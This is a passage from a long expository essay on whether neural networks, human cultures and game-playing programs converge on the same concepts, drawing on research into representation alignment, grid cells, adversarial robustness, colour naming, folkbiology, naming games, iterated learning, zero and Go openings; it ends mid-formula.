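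The link between capability and alignment also weakened. Among a million candidates, better language models no longer shared more of their ten nearest neighbours with the image network, though they still shared more of the nearest 1%. Koepke and colleagues also retested the original 1,024 items with 55 language models, many of them recent. When capability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than guessing the newer models' average. The trend partly continued on two tests that are closer to predicting text. The researchers did not improve the image networks at the same time, so improving both kinds of network might still bring them closer.

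Part of the gap must come from what captions leave out. A caption rarely gives a car's angle, so a language model cannot use the angle to find neighbours. Koepke and colleagues tested this with generated captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet pictures. Longer captions narrowed the gap, but the gains stopped at between 100 and 250 words. They then ranked all pairs of items by distance in each network and correlated the rankings. By this measure, agreement between language models and image networks was only 51% to 58% as high as agreement among image networks. By CKA, which depends mainly on a few broad directions, it was 83% to 92% as high.

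When the researchers ranked only the pairs within a single ImageNet class, agreement reached 77% to 85% of the level between image networks, higher than for the whole collection. This complicates the account above, because we would expect lower agreement within a class if the two kinds of network shared only coarse structure.

Two learners can both group cars together without ranking them in the same order, so the fall in fine agreement from 13.5% to 0.8% is weaker evidence against shared concepts than it seems. Whether they share finer concepts, such as a particular posture or shade, is more doubtful.

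### Why relations agree more than distances

You and colleagues used the original 1,024 items and the same 204 pairs of networks, so their results also concern fairly coarse structure. Every pair scored above chance both on nearest neighbours and on the spanning trees that link all the items, and both scores generally rose with the networks' size. The table shows how much of each score remained as the researchers lowered τ, because a lower τ requires the lengths of shared links to agree more closely.

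| τ | Weight of a link that is 10% longer in one network | Neighbour score remaining | Tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

These figures are roughly what one would expect if the lengths of shared links typically differed by 10% to 20%, so the near-total loss in the bottom row reflects a very demanding test more than a large disagreement about distances. A more informative result is that agreement rose less steeply with network size as You and colleagues made the test stricter. Larger networks agree more about which items belong together, but not much more about exactly how far apart they are. The pattern was the same for 143 pairs of video networks and language models.

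Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation. They suppose that every object has a short list of attributes that does not depend on the network, but that each network gives the attributes its own weights. If we ignore noise and overlap between different attributes, the similarity of two objects is

similarity(a, b) = Σ (weight in a × weight in b), over the attributes they share

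Suppose a wolf is furry, four-legged and wild, a dog is furry, four-legged and tame, and a trout is finned, aquatic and wild. In a network that gives every attribute a weight of 1, the wolf's similarity to the dog is 2 and its similarity to the trout is 1. In a network that gives wildness a weight of 1.2, the wolf's similarity to the trout rises to 1.44 (1.2 × 1.2), but the dog is still its nearest neighbour. The trout becomes nearest only if the weight exceeds about 1.41. Moderate differences in weighting therefore change the similarities without changing which animal is nearest.

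Bangachev and colleagues found some support for this account. Features from sparse autoencoders often matched better across networks than the raw activity did. Subtracting each network's average activity, which removes part of what is specific to its design, also improved the match. Language models and networks that represent whole texts agreed more about common words than about rare ones. The shortfall was roughly proportional to the inverse square root of a word's frequency, the same pattern as sampling noise. Retrained copies of one language model also agreed most on common tokens, so scarce data seems to limit agreement between networks whether or not they share a design.

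### Similarity that comes from the design

Networks can also be alike because engineers design them in similar ways. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim for human-like performance and favour designs that run well on the available hardware. Even rival companies' designs therefore have much in common.

One way to measure this influence is to compare networks before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) did so with 14 language models from eight families, using 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The untrained versions were more alike than the trained ones. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) made the same comparison for one pair of models, Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5, using pairs of related words and synonyms. The two papers' results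 agree when similarity is measured by CKA, but not when it is measured by comparing neighbours.

| Study | Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usama and Chang | CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Usama and Chang | Mutual nearest neighbours | 0.592 | 0.435 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit | CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit | Mutual nearest neighbours | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |

The CKA figures are weak evidence. Language models of this size typically have 2,000 to 4,000 neurons in a layer, and with 800 inputs, random activations in layers that wide would score about 0.7 to 0.8. Cárdenas Piepereit adds that a few extremely strong activations can dominate CKA in trained networks and hide whatever else the networks share.

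Usama and Chang's result for neighbours is too high to be chance, since unrelated representations would score below 0.01. A more likely cause is that untrained networks still preserve some properties of the text. Two problems with the same format and many of the same words will produce similar activity in almost any network of this type. The words in the other study shared much less surface text, which may be why its untrained networks hardly agreed. If so, untrained networks agree because they respond similarly to wording, and the neighbours that trained networks share on dissimilar words are better evidence of learning. One pair of models is not enough to confirm this explanation.

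Usama and Chang conclude that models start out similar and training makes them diverge, but in their figures this seems to happen mainly in the later layers. They divided each model at the first layer whose activity let a simple classifier predict whether the model's answer would be right. Trained models had an average CKA of 0.875 before that point, slightly above the untrained average, and 0.274 after it. Trained models may therefore encode a problem similarly but work towards an answer differently.

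Cárdenas Piepereit also tested whether a model's design matters more than which company trained it. Three of the models process each word using only the words before it, while FLAN-T5's encoder uses the words on both sides. The three came from different developers, but their CKA scores with one another were between 0.16 and 0.42, compared with at most 0.11 with FLAN-T5. On the nearest-neighbour measure, the two ranges overlapped.

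In a more practical test, Cárdenas Piepereit trained a small network to translate one model's activity into another's. Among the three similar designs, it picked out the right question from 20 in 45% to 50% of cases. It did no better than the 5% expected from guessing when translating from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5. Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted translated activity into a model while it was writing. This shifted the output towards the original question for only one of three model pairs, so activity that researchers can match across models may have little effect when they move it from one model to another.

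### Do networks that navigate develop grid cells?

Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute about design. Rats have neurons called grid cells. Each one is active when the rat is at any of many points on the floor, and these points form a repeating hexagonal pattern. Many neuroscientists think grid cells help an animal track its position by adding up its own movements, a process called path integration. When researchers trained artificial networks on path integration, they found units with similar patterns, so brains and artificial networks seemed to have reached the same solution separately.

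Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete objected in *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience* (2022) that such results may depend more on how researchers set up the networks than on the task. The experiments described in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) partly support this objection. In the earliest, by Cueva and Wei, the grids were often square. Some later networks produced hexagonal grids in several separate groups, as brains do, but only after their designers divided the network into groups. Other researchers trained networks to predict the activity of place cells, which each respond to one location, and defined each cell's activity as a peak with a dip around it.

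That definition already favours grids. Any pattern of activity over a floor can be described as a sum of waves. A plain peak consists mainly of long waves, but a peak with a dip around it is strongest at one wavelength. A network with limited capacity can do well by using waves of that length. Three such waves at 60 degrees to one another add up to a hexagonal grid, and two at right angles add up to a square one.

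Li, Deng and Wang take the opposite view in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020). They produced grid cells in networks that navigate by sight, and grid-like responses in networks whose tasks had nothing to do with space. But they obtained the grid cells "under a proper setting of training parameters", which is close to what the critics say. Also, if similar responses arise in networks that don't navigate, finding them in networks that do is poor evidence that navigation requires them.

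Path integration may explain why the grids align, even if the choice of target explains much of their pattern. According to the 2026 review, networks that only have to encode locations efficiently can develop hexagonal grids, but the grids point in different directions. Adding path integration lines them up, as in the brain. A fair test of convergence would vary the targets and other settings widely and report what share of all runs produce grids.

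### Pictures on which networks and people disagree

Networks can agree with one another and still differ from people. An image classifier usually gives the same answers as people on ordinary photographs. But someone who knows how the classifier works can calculate a very slight change to the pixels that makes it label a dog as a car, although people still see a dog. Such changes often fool other networks too, even ones of a different design, so the networks have evidently converged on something that people don't share.

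Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, suggest that the usual training method is partly to blame. It links fixed arrays of pixels to labels, whereas people see an object from many distances, in and out of focus, with their eyes constantly moving. A network trained on labelled photographs could learn any of many ways of classifying that agree with people on nearly all natural pictures, and an attacker searches for images on which the network and people disagree.

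They changed the design to make the classifier's input more like human vision. The procedure has three parts:

1. Make four copies of each picture, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. Shift each copy slightly and add random noise and small changes in contrast and colour. The network learns to classify all four at once.
2. Read a separate prediction from each of the network's layers. In an ordinary network, a change that makes the final layers respond to a dog as a car leaves most earlier layers still responding to a dog.
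3. Combine the predictions so that a few fooled layers cannot decide the result. Suppose three layers give "car" scores of 20, 1 and 0, and each gives "dog" a score of 5. The average favours "car", by 7 to 5, but the middle score favours "dog", by 5 to 1. The actual method first rescales the scores and uses the third-highest one for each class.

They tested the classifiers with a standard set of attacks that could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. An ordinary combination of ten networks got almost nothing right. On CIFAR-10, the multi-resolution input alone raised accuracy under attack to about 40%. Combining layers brought it to about 50%, and combining three such networks to about 70%. None of these networks had trained on attacked pictures. In the changes needed to fool them, people could see features of the class that the attacker was aiming for, rather than noise.

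The size of the gain is in dispute. The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 test pictures, so the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. A standard attack also gives only an upper limit on robustness. Random noise and the selection of scores can make the best direction of attack harder to calculate without making the classifier more like a person. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-examined the method, and Fort responded in 2025 with a note about implementation errors in recent attacks on it. The more interpretable changes suggest that design can bring a network's categories closer to human ones, but the accuracy figures can't show how much closer.

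The experiment also shows a weakness in most tests of convergence, which use ordinary pictures and sentences. Learners that match on these may still differ on cases designed to separate them, as the 100 BERT networks did, so researchers should also search for inputs on which learners disagree.

### Are the networks only copying people?

Nearly all of these networks learned from material that people made or selected. A language model can link lemons with canaries because people who had seen both wrote about them. People also choose what to photograph, usually place it near the middle of the frame, and describe the parts that interest them. Networks might therefore agree because they all learned human habits of attention and description, rather than because the world has only one good set of concepts.

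Some direct evidence supports this objection. Usama and Chang cite a 2025 study by Zeyu Li and colleagues, *Causes and consequences of representational similarity in machine learning models*, for the claim that overlap in data and tasks makes networks alike. Koepke and colleagues likewise expect networks trained on overlapping internet data to agree on broad categories.

Training networks on different data sets makes them only a little more independent. Huh and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lenc and Vedaldi stitched together one network trained on ImageNet's photographs of objects and another trained on photographs of places. The combined network performed well, but people had taken and labelled both sets of photographs.

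Colour provides better evidence of convergence. Huh and colleagues estimated the similarity of colours from how often they appear near each other in photographs, and compared the results with those from language models trained on text. Both roughly matched the similarities people perceive. Copying people's words is unlikely to explain this, because the colours in a photograph do not depend on vocabulary. But people chose the photographs, and engineers design cameras to record colour much as human eyes do.

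Human brains seem to offer a comparison with a learner trained on different data, because people learn from sight, sound and action as well as words. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 brain-imaging studies, most of which use a language model's activity to predict a person's brain activity during the same story or picture. Larger models often predict it better. But when one study compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. In another, models trained on 100 million words did almost as well as models trained on billions.

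Even a close match with the brain would not answer the objection, because the model learned from text that people produced and may have picked up their way of organising the world from it. Touch and sight are more independent sources. In 1688 William Molyneux asked whether a person born blind who gained sight could recognise by eye the shapes they knew by touch. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that blind children who gain sight can quickly learn to do this. Nobody wrote or selected what the children felt and saw, but each child's brain processed both, so shared design could still explain the match.

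An experiment has to vary the world and its describers independently to separate the effects of the world from the effects of how it is described, and this can be done in simulation. Suppose the objects in two simulated worlds vary in shape and colour, but shape determines how they behave in one world and colour does in the other. One group of simulated describers talks mostly about shape and another mostly about colour. Researchers would train networks on recordings and descriptions from each combination of world and describers, then compare how the networks group the same new objects.

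| Training data of the two networks | Agreement if the world decides | Agreement if the describers decide |
|---|---|---|
| Same world, same describers | High | High |
| Same world, different describers | High | Low |
| Different worlds, same describers | Low | High |
| Different worlds, different describers | Low | Low |

Most current comparisons of language models and image networks fall in the top row, where the two explanations predict the same result. Comparisons in the middle rows would distinguish between them. The experiment would also need several seeds for each combination, and untrained networks to measure how much agreement the design produces. The answer may well be a mixture, in which networks share some distinctions because the world's structure makes them very useful for prediction, and share others that hardly affect prediction because the people describing the world use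 them.

People write simulations, so researchers would also want real-world data that nobody selected for being interesting. They could train one network on recordings from randomly placed cameras and microphones, and another on touch and movement data from robots that explore without human instructions. If both networks grouped objects as people do, they could not have copied the groupings from human descriptions. The sensors would still limit what the networks could learn. For instance, a camera built for visible light does not record the ultraviolet markings that many insects use to tell flowers apart.

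## Which concepts human cultures reach separately

Unlike networks trained on human material, some human cultures developed for thousands of years with little or no contact with each other, so copying cannot explain every concept they share. Shared biology might still explain these concepts, and neighbouring cultures might have borrowed from each other.

### Colour words

Colours shade into one another, yet every language divides them into a few categories. In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay compared 20 languages and claimed that all of them draw their basic colour words from the same eleven categories. They also claimed that languages add these words in a largely fixed order, starting with dark and light, then red. Critics objected that most of the speakers lived near San Francisco and knew English.

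The World Color Survey was a much larger test, covering 110 languages of non-industrialised societies. *The Biological Basis of a Universal Constraint on Color Naming* describes how interviewers asked each speaker to name 320 coloured chips, in forty hues at eight levels of lightness, and to pick the best example of each colour word. Statistical analyses of the answers supported universal constraints on colour naming, but researchers still dispute their origin.

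The survey's method may not suit every language. An article from the John Templeton Foundation mentions speakers who were not used to separating hue from pattern and texture, and others who declined to name three-quarters of the chips. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* (Lindsey, Brown and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar case among hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. The Hadza left many chips unnamed and agreed on few of the rest. The familiar categories appeared only when the researchers pooled the ways different individuals used their words, so the community as a whole had the beginnings of a system that few of its members used in full.

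### Simplicity against accuracy

In 2007 Terry Regier, Paul Kay and Naveen Khetarpal proposed that colour vocabularies are good ways of dividing up the colours people see, because they group similar colours and separate dissimilar ones. They tested this proposal only on systems with up to six categories. *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* (Jraissati and Douven, 2017) found that it gave mixed results for seven to ten categories and poor results for eleven, the number in most industrialised societies.

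Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, replaced it with a trade-off. A vocabulary should be simple, but it should also let a listener work out which colour the speaker has in mind. The best vocabulary has the lowest cost:

cost = I(M; W) − β · I(W; Y)

M is the chip the speaker wants to describe, W is the word, and Y is the colour the speaker has in mind, which may differ slightly from the chip because perception is imprecise. The first term is complexity, the number of bits the word conveys about the chip. The second is accuracy, the number of bits the word gives the listener about Y. β sets the weight given to accuracy.

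Suppose there are four equally common colours, red, yellow, green and blue. A speaker describing red has yellow in mind 10% of the time, and a speaker describing yellow has red in mind equally often. Green and blue are more alike, so speakers mix them up 20% of the time. The table compares six vocabularies for these colours.

| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | Cheapest of the six when β is |
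|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | Below 1 |
| Red or yellow; green or blue | 1 | 1.00 | 1 to 1.9 |
| Red or green; yellow or blue | 1 | 0.40 | Never |
| Red; yellow; green or blue | 1.5 | 1.27 | 1.9 to 3.6 |
| Red or yellow; green; blue | 1.5 | 1.14 | Never |
| A word for each | 2 | 1.40 | Above 3.6 |

Four of the six vocabularies are the best at some value of β, so languages can differ widely and all be efficient. The other two are never the best, because for each of them another vocabulary is just as simple and more accurate. If green and blue were as easy to tell apart as red and yellow, the two three-word vocabularies would be equally good, and only a language's history could explain which one it used.

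Zaslavsky and colleagues applied the formula to the survey languages and American English, and found all close to the theoretical limit. The average shortfall was 0.18 for languages left out when they fitted the model, compared with 0.70 for an older measure that counts colour words. The actual vocabularies also resembled the optimal ones. In *Information-theoretic efficiency and semantic variation* (2018), the same researchers add that the optimal categories have soft boundaries and leave some regions inconsistently named, as real languages do.

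The fit is impressive because only β varies between languages, but the researchers chose each β to bring the language as close to the limit as possible. They also took the distances between colours from a model of human vision. The languages may therefore have converged on a good way to divide the colours that humans see, which might not suit an animal with different eyes.

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) argue in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* that colour naming can be efficient without human biology. Their neural networks played a game in which they had to communicate colours, and developed vocabularies with much the same balance of simplicity and accuracy as human languages. The networks reached this balance only when they had to use discrete symbols, like words.

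Languages also seem to stay efficient as they change. *The evolution of color naming reflects pressure for efficiency* reports that colour naming in Nafaanra, a language of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, changed over four decades but stayed near the limit of efficiency, a result that random drift would be unlikely to produce.

However, Twomey, Brainard and Plotkin (2023) show in *Historical constraints on the evolution of efficient color naming* that a language's existing colour words bias which efficient system it reaches when it adds another word. Vocabularies that grow one word at a time reach fewer of the possible efficient systems than vocabularies of the same size built from scratch. Colour naming therefore converges on a small family of efficient systems, but which of them a language reaches is path dependent.

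### Animals and plants

Living things fall into more obvious groups than colours do. Someone who knows that an animal is a trout can predict its shape, its diet and much of its anatomy, so "trout" is a plausible natural latent. Berlin argued that traditional societies everywhere treat groups at this level, such as trout and oak, as more important than broader ones such as fish and tree.

Coley, Medin and colleagues (1996), in *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought*, tested this with American students and with Itza' Maya, who farm and hunt in the rainforest of Guatemala. The researchers asked questions such as "All trout have enzyme X. How likely is it that all fish have it?" Both groups were confident about extending a property to all members of a kind such as trout or oak, but much less confident about extending it to all fish or all trees.

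The researchers had not expected this of the students, because earlier work had found that American students organise their knowledge of nature at the level of fish and trees. They suggest that students learn from names that the lower level is important. Anyone who has heard of red oaks and white oaks can guess that oaks have a lot in common, even without being able to recognise one. If so, the two groups agree partly for different reasons, since the Itza' draw on experience and the students on their language.

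The groups differed more in how they sorted and reasoned about mammals. Coley and colleagues describe a 1997 study by López, Atran and others in which Itza' people and University of Michigan students sorted cards naming local species. The students sorted mainly by size, while the Itza' often sorted by habitat and behaviour. For example, the Itza' put monkeys with other climbing mammals and left the otter by itself because it was the only one that lives in water.

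The participants then judged which of two diseases was likelier to affect all the mammals on an island. One disease affected two similar species and the other two dissimilar species, according to each group's own sorting. Students chose the disease of the dissimilar pair 96% of the time, and Itza' only 35%. When checking corn, the Itza' preferred to take cobs from two bags rather than two cobs from one, so they did understand the value of a varied sample. But when judging diseases, they reasoned about how a disease would spread. One woman thought rats and mice would easily infect each other, whereas tapirs and squirrels would probably need something like a bat to carry the disease between them.

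To test whether culture was the cause, the researchers gave similar problems about trees to three groups of experts in the Chicago area. Taxonomists chose the dissimilar pair 86% of the time and landscapers 71%, but park maintenance workers chose it only 27% of the time, even less often than the Itza'. The maintenance workers gave similar reasons to the Itza', such as how widely a tree is planted and how easily it catches disease. People who share a language and a city can therefore draw quite different inferences about the same species, and people on different continents can reason alike if they deal with living things in similar ways.

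### Word meanings in 41 languages

Colour and biology are only two domains. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, compared 1,010 everyday meanings across 41 languages from ten families. A computer program represented each word by the contexts in which it appears in that language's Wikipedia. The comparison had three steps, for which "beautiful" and the French "beau" can serve as an example:

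1. Find the words closest to "beautiful" in English. These include "colourful" (0.55), "love" (0.53) and "delicate" (0.51).
2. Find how close their translations are to "beau" in French. The figures are 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20.
3. Correlate the two lists over 100 such neighbours, repeat the procedure from French to English, and average the two results.

A score of 1 would mean that the two words relate to their neighbours in the same way. Two collections of English text scored only 0.53 on average when compared with each other, so 0.53 is a better benchmark than 1.

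Words for numbers, time and close relatives aligned best, with scores from 0.49 to 0.84. "Food" scored 0.42, "dog" 0.37 and "water" 0.28, while "move", "branch" and "feather" scored between 0.12 and 0.14. Thompson and colleagues found that concrete words aligned no better than abstract ones, which is evidence against the view that words simply label things everyone can see. They think the best-aligned domains stand out for their internal structure. For instance, sex and generation are enough to relate most words for close family to one another.

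Culture, history and geography together predicted about 36% of the variation in alignment between languages. Word meanings aligned better between societies with more customs in common, even after the researchers controlled for distance and shared linguistic ancestry. For example, words for food, animals and farming aligned better between societies that got their food in similar ways.

*Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis et al., 2023) reached a different conclusion about concrete words. According to UChicago News, it found that words such as "hand" and "tree" vary less between languages than words such as "truth" and "democracy". It also found more similarity within domains than across them. Whether concrete words vary less between languages than abstract ones therefore remains an open question.

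These scores are an imperfect guide to whether cultures have the same concepts. Speakers of two languages may call exactly the same animals dogs but write about them differently, as hunting companions in one language and as pets in the other. This would lower the score even though they agree on what a dog is. High scores for time and number are poor evidence of separate discovery, because many societies borrowed the seven-day week, the twelve-month calendar and decimal numerals from others.

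Two languages can follow the same principle of efficiency and still draw the boundaries between categories in different places. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) reports that Dutch and French speakers name bottles, jars and similar containers in overlapping and inconsistent ways, yet both naming systems are close to the same theoretical limit on efficiency as colour words.

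### How groups agree when individuals do not

*Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) estimates that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different meanings within the population. The study asked people to rate how similar things are and say which features they have, then grouped people with similar answers. People were mostly unaware of these differences and wrongly expected others to share their meaning. The estimate must depend partly on how different two meanings have to be to count as separate. Comparisons between languages ignore this variation by treating each language as if its speakers agreed on what words mean, and it raises the question of how whole societies could converge on a concept if their members do not.

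*Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations* (Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola, 2021) investigated this with an online game. The researchers created a series of 1,500 unfamiliar shapes, each slightly different from the last, with no natural boundaries. In each round, the game paired players at random and showed both the same three shapes. One player, the speaker, saw which shape was the target and typed a name of up to six letters for it. The other had to use the name to pick the target. A correct choice earned both players ten cents and a wrong one cost them a cent. Players never saw the same shape twice, so they could reuse a name only by applying it to a group of shapes.

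The 1,480 players formed 80 pairs and 60 larger groups, 15 each of 6, 8, 24 and 50 people. They played at least 100 rounds and came up with nearly 5,000 names. To compare two groups, the researchers divided the number of names that both had adopted by the number that at least one had adopted. Two groups with three names each, two of them in common, would score 2/4, or 50%.

Separate pairs shared only 6% of their names and divided the shapes in different ways. Separate groups of 50 shared 50% of their names and divided the shapes so similarly that the researchers could detect no difference. The large groups were more alike even though their players encountered more names than players in pairs did. With extra rounds, the pairs only became more settled in their separate systems.

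The proposed explanation is a tipping point: a name spreads once about a quarter of a group has thought of it. A few names, such as "crab" and "bunny", occurred to many players independently, while most occurred to very few. Large groups would therefore nearly always adopt the common names, but pairs often wouldn't.

Suppose 35% of people think of "crab" and 2% think of each of many rarer names. In a pair, one player is half the group, so any name either player thinks of passes the threshold. In 88% of pairs, at least one player will think of a rare name. In a group of 50, a name needs 13 people to pass. "Crab" will reach that number about 93% of the time, while a given rare name almost never will. Like a large opinion poll, a large group reliably finds the most popular answer even though its members disagree.

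To test whether "crab" was popular only because it fitted the shapes better, the researchers placed confederates, who made up 37% of the players, in six groups of 24. The confederates used the rare name "sumo" for the shapes that others usually called crabs. "Sumo" won in all six groups, although "crab" came up in each. These groups had 58% of their names in common, compared with 35% for ordinary groups of the same size. A name's popularity could therefore outweigh how well it fitted, and the same feedback can lock in an arbitrary choice.

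All the players were native English speakers living in the United States, so their first guesses came from a common culture. The experiment shows that large groups can amplify a bias they already share, but not that groups with different biases would converge. If different names came to mind first in two societies, each might settle firmly on its own name, as the "sumo" groups did.

### Chains of learners

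Shared biases can also come to dominate what is learned as one generation teaches the next. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analyse a chain in which each learner infers a language from the previous learner's examples and then produces examples for the next.

They assume that all learners start with the same prior, which assigns an initial probability to each possible language. Each learner has one teacher, knows how often speakers make errors, and updates these probabilities correctly by Bayes' rule. The learner then picks a language at random in proportion to its updated probability. The chain must also be able to get from any language to any other. Under these assumptions, the probability that a late learner speaks a given language approaches that language's prior probability, whatever the first learner spoke.

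To see why, suppose that teachers already speak each language h as often as the prior predicts. Learners then hear each set of examples d exactly as often as they would expect, and averaging their conclusions over all the examples gives back the prior:

Σ P(h | d) · P(d) = P(h)

Once a chain reaches the prior proportions, it therefore stays there. A chain that starts anywhere else moves towards them, because each new learner applies the prior again, while the first language enters the chain only once.

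Suppose a word could have either of two meanings, A or B, which agree about half of all objects. Learners initially give A a probability of 60%. Each learner sees one object and hears whether the word applies to it, and speakers make errors 5% of the time. Consider a learner whose teacher uses meaning B:

- Half the time, the object is one on which A and B agree. The example tells the learner nothing, so the probability of choosing A stays at 60%.
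- In 47.5% of cases, the example correctly points to B, and the probability of choosing A falls to 7%.
- In 2.5% of cases, an error points to A, and the probability rises to 97%.

Together these give a 36% chance that the learner chooses A. Repeating the calculation gives the following chances.

| Learner after the first speaker | If the first speaker used A | If the first speaker used B |
|---|---|---|
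| 1 | 76% | 36% |
| 2 | 66% | 50% |
| 3 | 63% | 56% |
| 4 | 61% | 58% |
| 5 | 60% | 59% |

After five learners, almost nothing remains of the first speaker's meaning. But if the two meanings differed for every object and speakers never made errors, each learner would copy the teacher perfectly and the first meaning would last forever.

The result also changes if learners always choose the more probable meaning instead of picking at random. In the example, A's long-run share then rises to about 95% for any initial preference between 50% and 95%. A nearly universal concept could therefore result from a very slight bias.

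Griffiths and Kalish stress that the prior need not be innate. It includes anything that makes some languages easier to learn than others, such as limited memory or experience outside language. Two cultures might therefore share a prior because their members have the same brains or have seen the same world. The theorem does not distinguish these causes, so agreement between chains is not by itself evidence that the world has only one good set of concepts.

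*Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier, 2023) combined this kind of transmission with the need to communicate. Neural networks that both learned from earlier networks and communicated with each other developed efficient colour vocabularies like those of people. *Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias* (2025) passed random colour vocabularies through chains of large language models, which reorganised them much as human learners do. However, those models were trained on a great deal of human writing about colour, so they may have learned their bias from it.

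### A sign for an empty place

The clearest cases of separate discovery come from traditions that could not have borrowed from each other. One is zero in positional notation, in which the value of a digit depends on its place. Babylonian scribes counted in sixties, so a one followed by a one could mean 61 (60 + 1) or, with an empty place between them, 3,601 (3,600 + 1). For well over a thousand years they left a gap or relied on context. By about 300 BCE they were using a sign to mark the empty place.

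Maya scribes also marked empty places, certainly by the fourth century CE. One of their dates, which modern scholars write as 8.16.0.0.0, has eight periods of 144,000 days, sixteen of 7,200 days and nothing in the three lower places, for a total of 1,267,200 days.

The evidence that these inventions were independent is strong. The ancestors of the Maya reached the Americas many thousands of years before anyone wrote numbers, and archaeologists have found no sign of later contact with Babylonia. The systems also differ in ways that borrowing would not explain. Maya scribes counted mainly in twenties, but made one place in the calendar worth eighteen of the place below it, so that it equaled 360 days, close to a year. Their signs for zero do not resemble the Babylonian one. The independence of the Indian zero, from which the modern one descends, is less certain, because Indian astronomers learned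 from Greek astronomers, who had adopted Babylonian numerals and used a sign for an empty place.

The two traditions agreed because both already used positional notation, which arose separately only a few times. Scribes who use it have to distinguish 61 from 3,601, and there are few ways to do so. Romans and Egyptians wrote numbers without place values, so they had no empty places to mark. As with citrate use in bacteria, an uncommon earlier change made the later one much more likely.

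How much the traditions share also depends on what counts as zero. Babylonian scribes used their sign to mark an empty place within a number, whereas the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta treated zero as a number and in 628 CE gave rules for adding, subtracting and multiplying with it. Maya scholars may also have treated zero as a number, but Spanish missionaries burned most of their books and only four are known to survive.

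## Chess and Go openings found by people and by self-play

People in separate cultures still have the same kind of brain. In chess and Go, researchers can compare people with programs that learn by playing against themselves, which have neither human brains nor human teachers.

The opening is the first stage of a chess game, when both sides bring their pieces into play. Players memorise many opening sequences, and the common ones have names, such as the Sicilian Defence. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. They usually begin in the corners. A joseki is a standard sequence of corner moves that players believe gives neither side a major advantage.

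Every player faces the same starting position and nearly the same rules, so hidden environmental differences cannot explain differences in play, as they might with wild fish. Written records go back centuries, and there are far more possible openings than anyone could try. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, counts about 94 quadrillion ways to play the first seven moves of Go. There are 16,902 ways to play the first two moves, even if rotations and mirror images count as the same, but only 256 occur in a database of 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024, and eight of those account for 90% of the games. Players might agree on these eight because these openings are the best or because players copy each other.

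### How players copy one another

Fashion and reputation have influenced openings. Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman (2023), in *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess*, note that eighteenth-century players could consider declining a gambit (the offer of a piece) ungentlemanly, and that they rarely began with the queen's pawn. In Go, one reply in a standard opening was gaining popularity around 1990 and had a respectable win rate, but in 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, called it poor. According to Beheim, it disappeared from professional play shortly afterwards.

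Beheim, Thigpen and McElreath (2014), in *Strategic social learning and the population dynamics of human behavior*, measured how other players' choices influenced Black's first move in 31,137 professional Go games. Black nearly always begins near a corner, at either the 4-4 point, on the fourth line from both nearby edges, or the 3-4 point. Their model predicted whether Black would choose the 4-4 point from how often that player and other players had used it in the previous two years, and how well it had worked for each.

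An average player chose the 4-4 point in 53.2% of games. This rose to 58.7% for a player who had used it in 60% of their own recent games, and to 59.0% when it had appeared in 60% of everyone's recent games. Other players' choices therefore predicted a player's move about as well as the player's own habits did. Popularity had a stronger effect when the move was also winning more games than its rival. Players aged 14 to 18 followed the trend most closely and relied least on their own experience.

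Players also adapt to their opponents. The Japanese professional Takemiya Masaki began using the 4-4 point in 1968 and did better with it than Black usually did. By 1977 it appeared in 78% of games. Meanwhile, White players had found better replies, and their use of the earlier standard reply fell from nearly 80% to about 30%. Use of the 4-4 point then declined before peaking again at 82% in 1996. Beheim and colleagues describe this as an arms race. Their figures are correlations, however, and some of the apparent copying may come from players who studied the same new games and independently reached the same conclusion.

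Lappo and colleagues used 3.45 million chess games played by strong players between 1971 and 2019. Their baseline is pure copying, in which everyone who reaches a position picks a move at random from last year's games in that position. If 600 of last year's 1,000 players made a certain move, about 60% will make it this year, apart from random variation. The full model adjusts last year's count of each move i:

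weight of move i = exp(βᵢ · yᵢ) × fᵢ(share of move i) × count of move i

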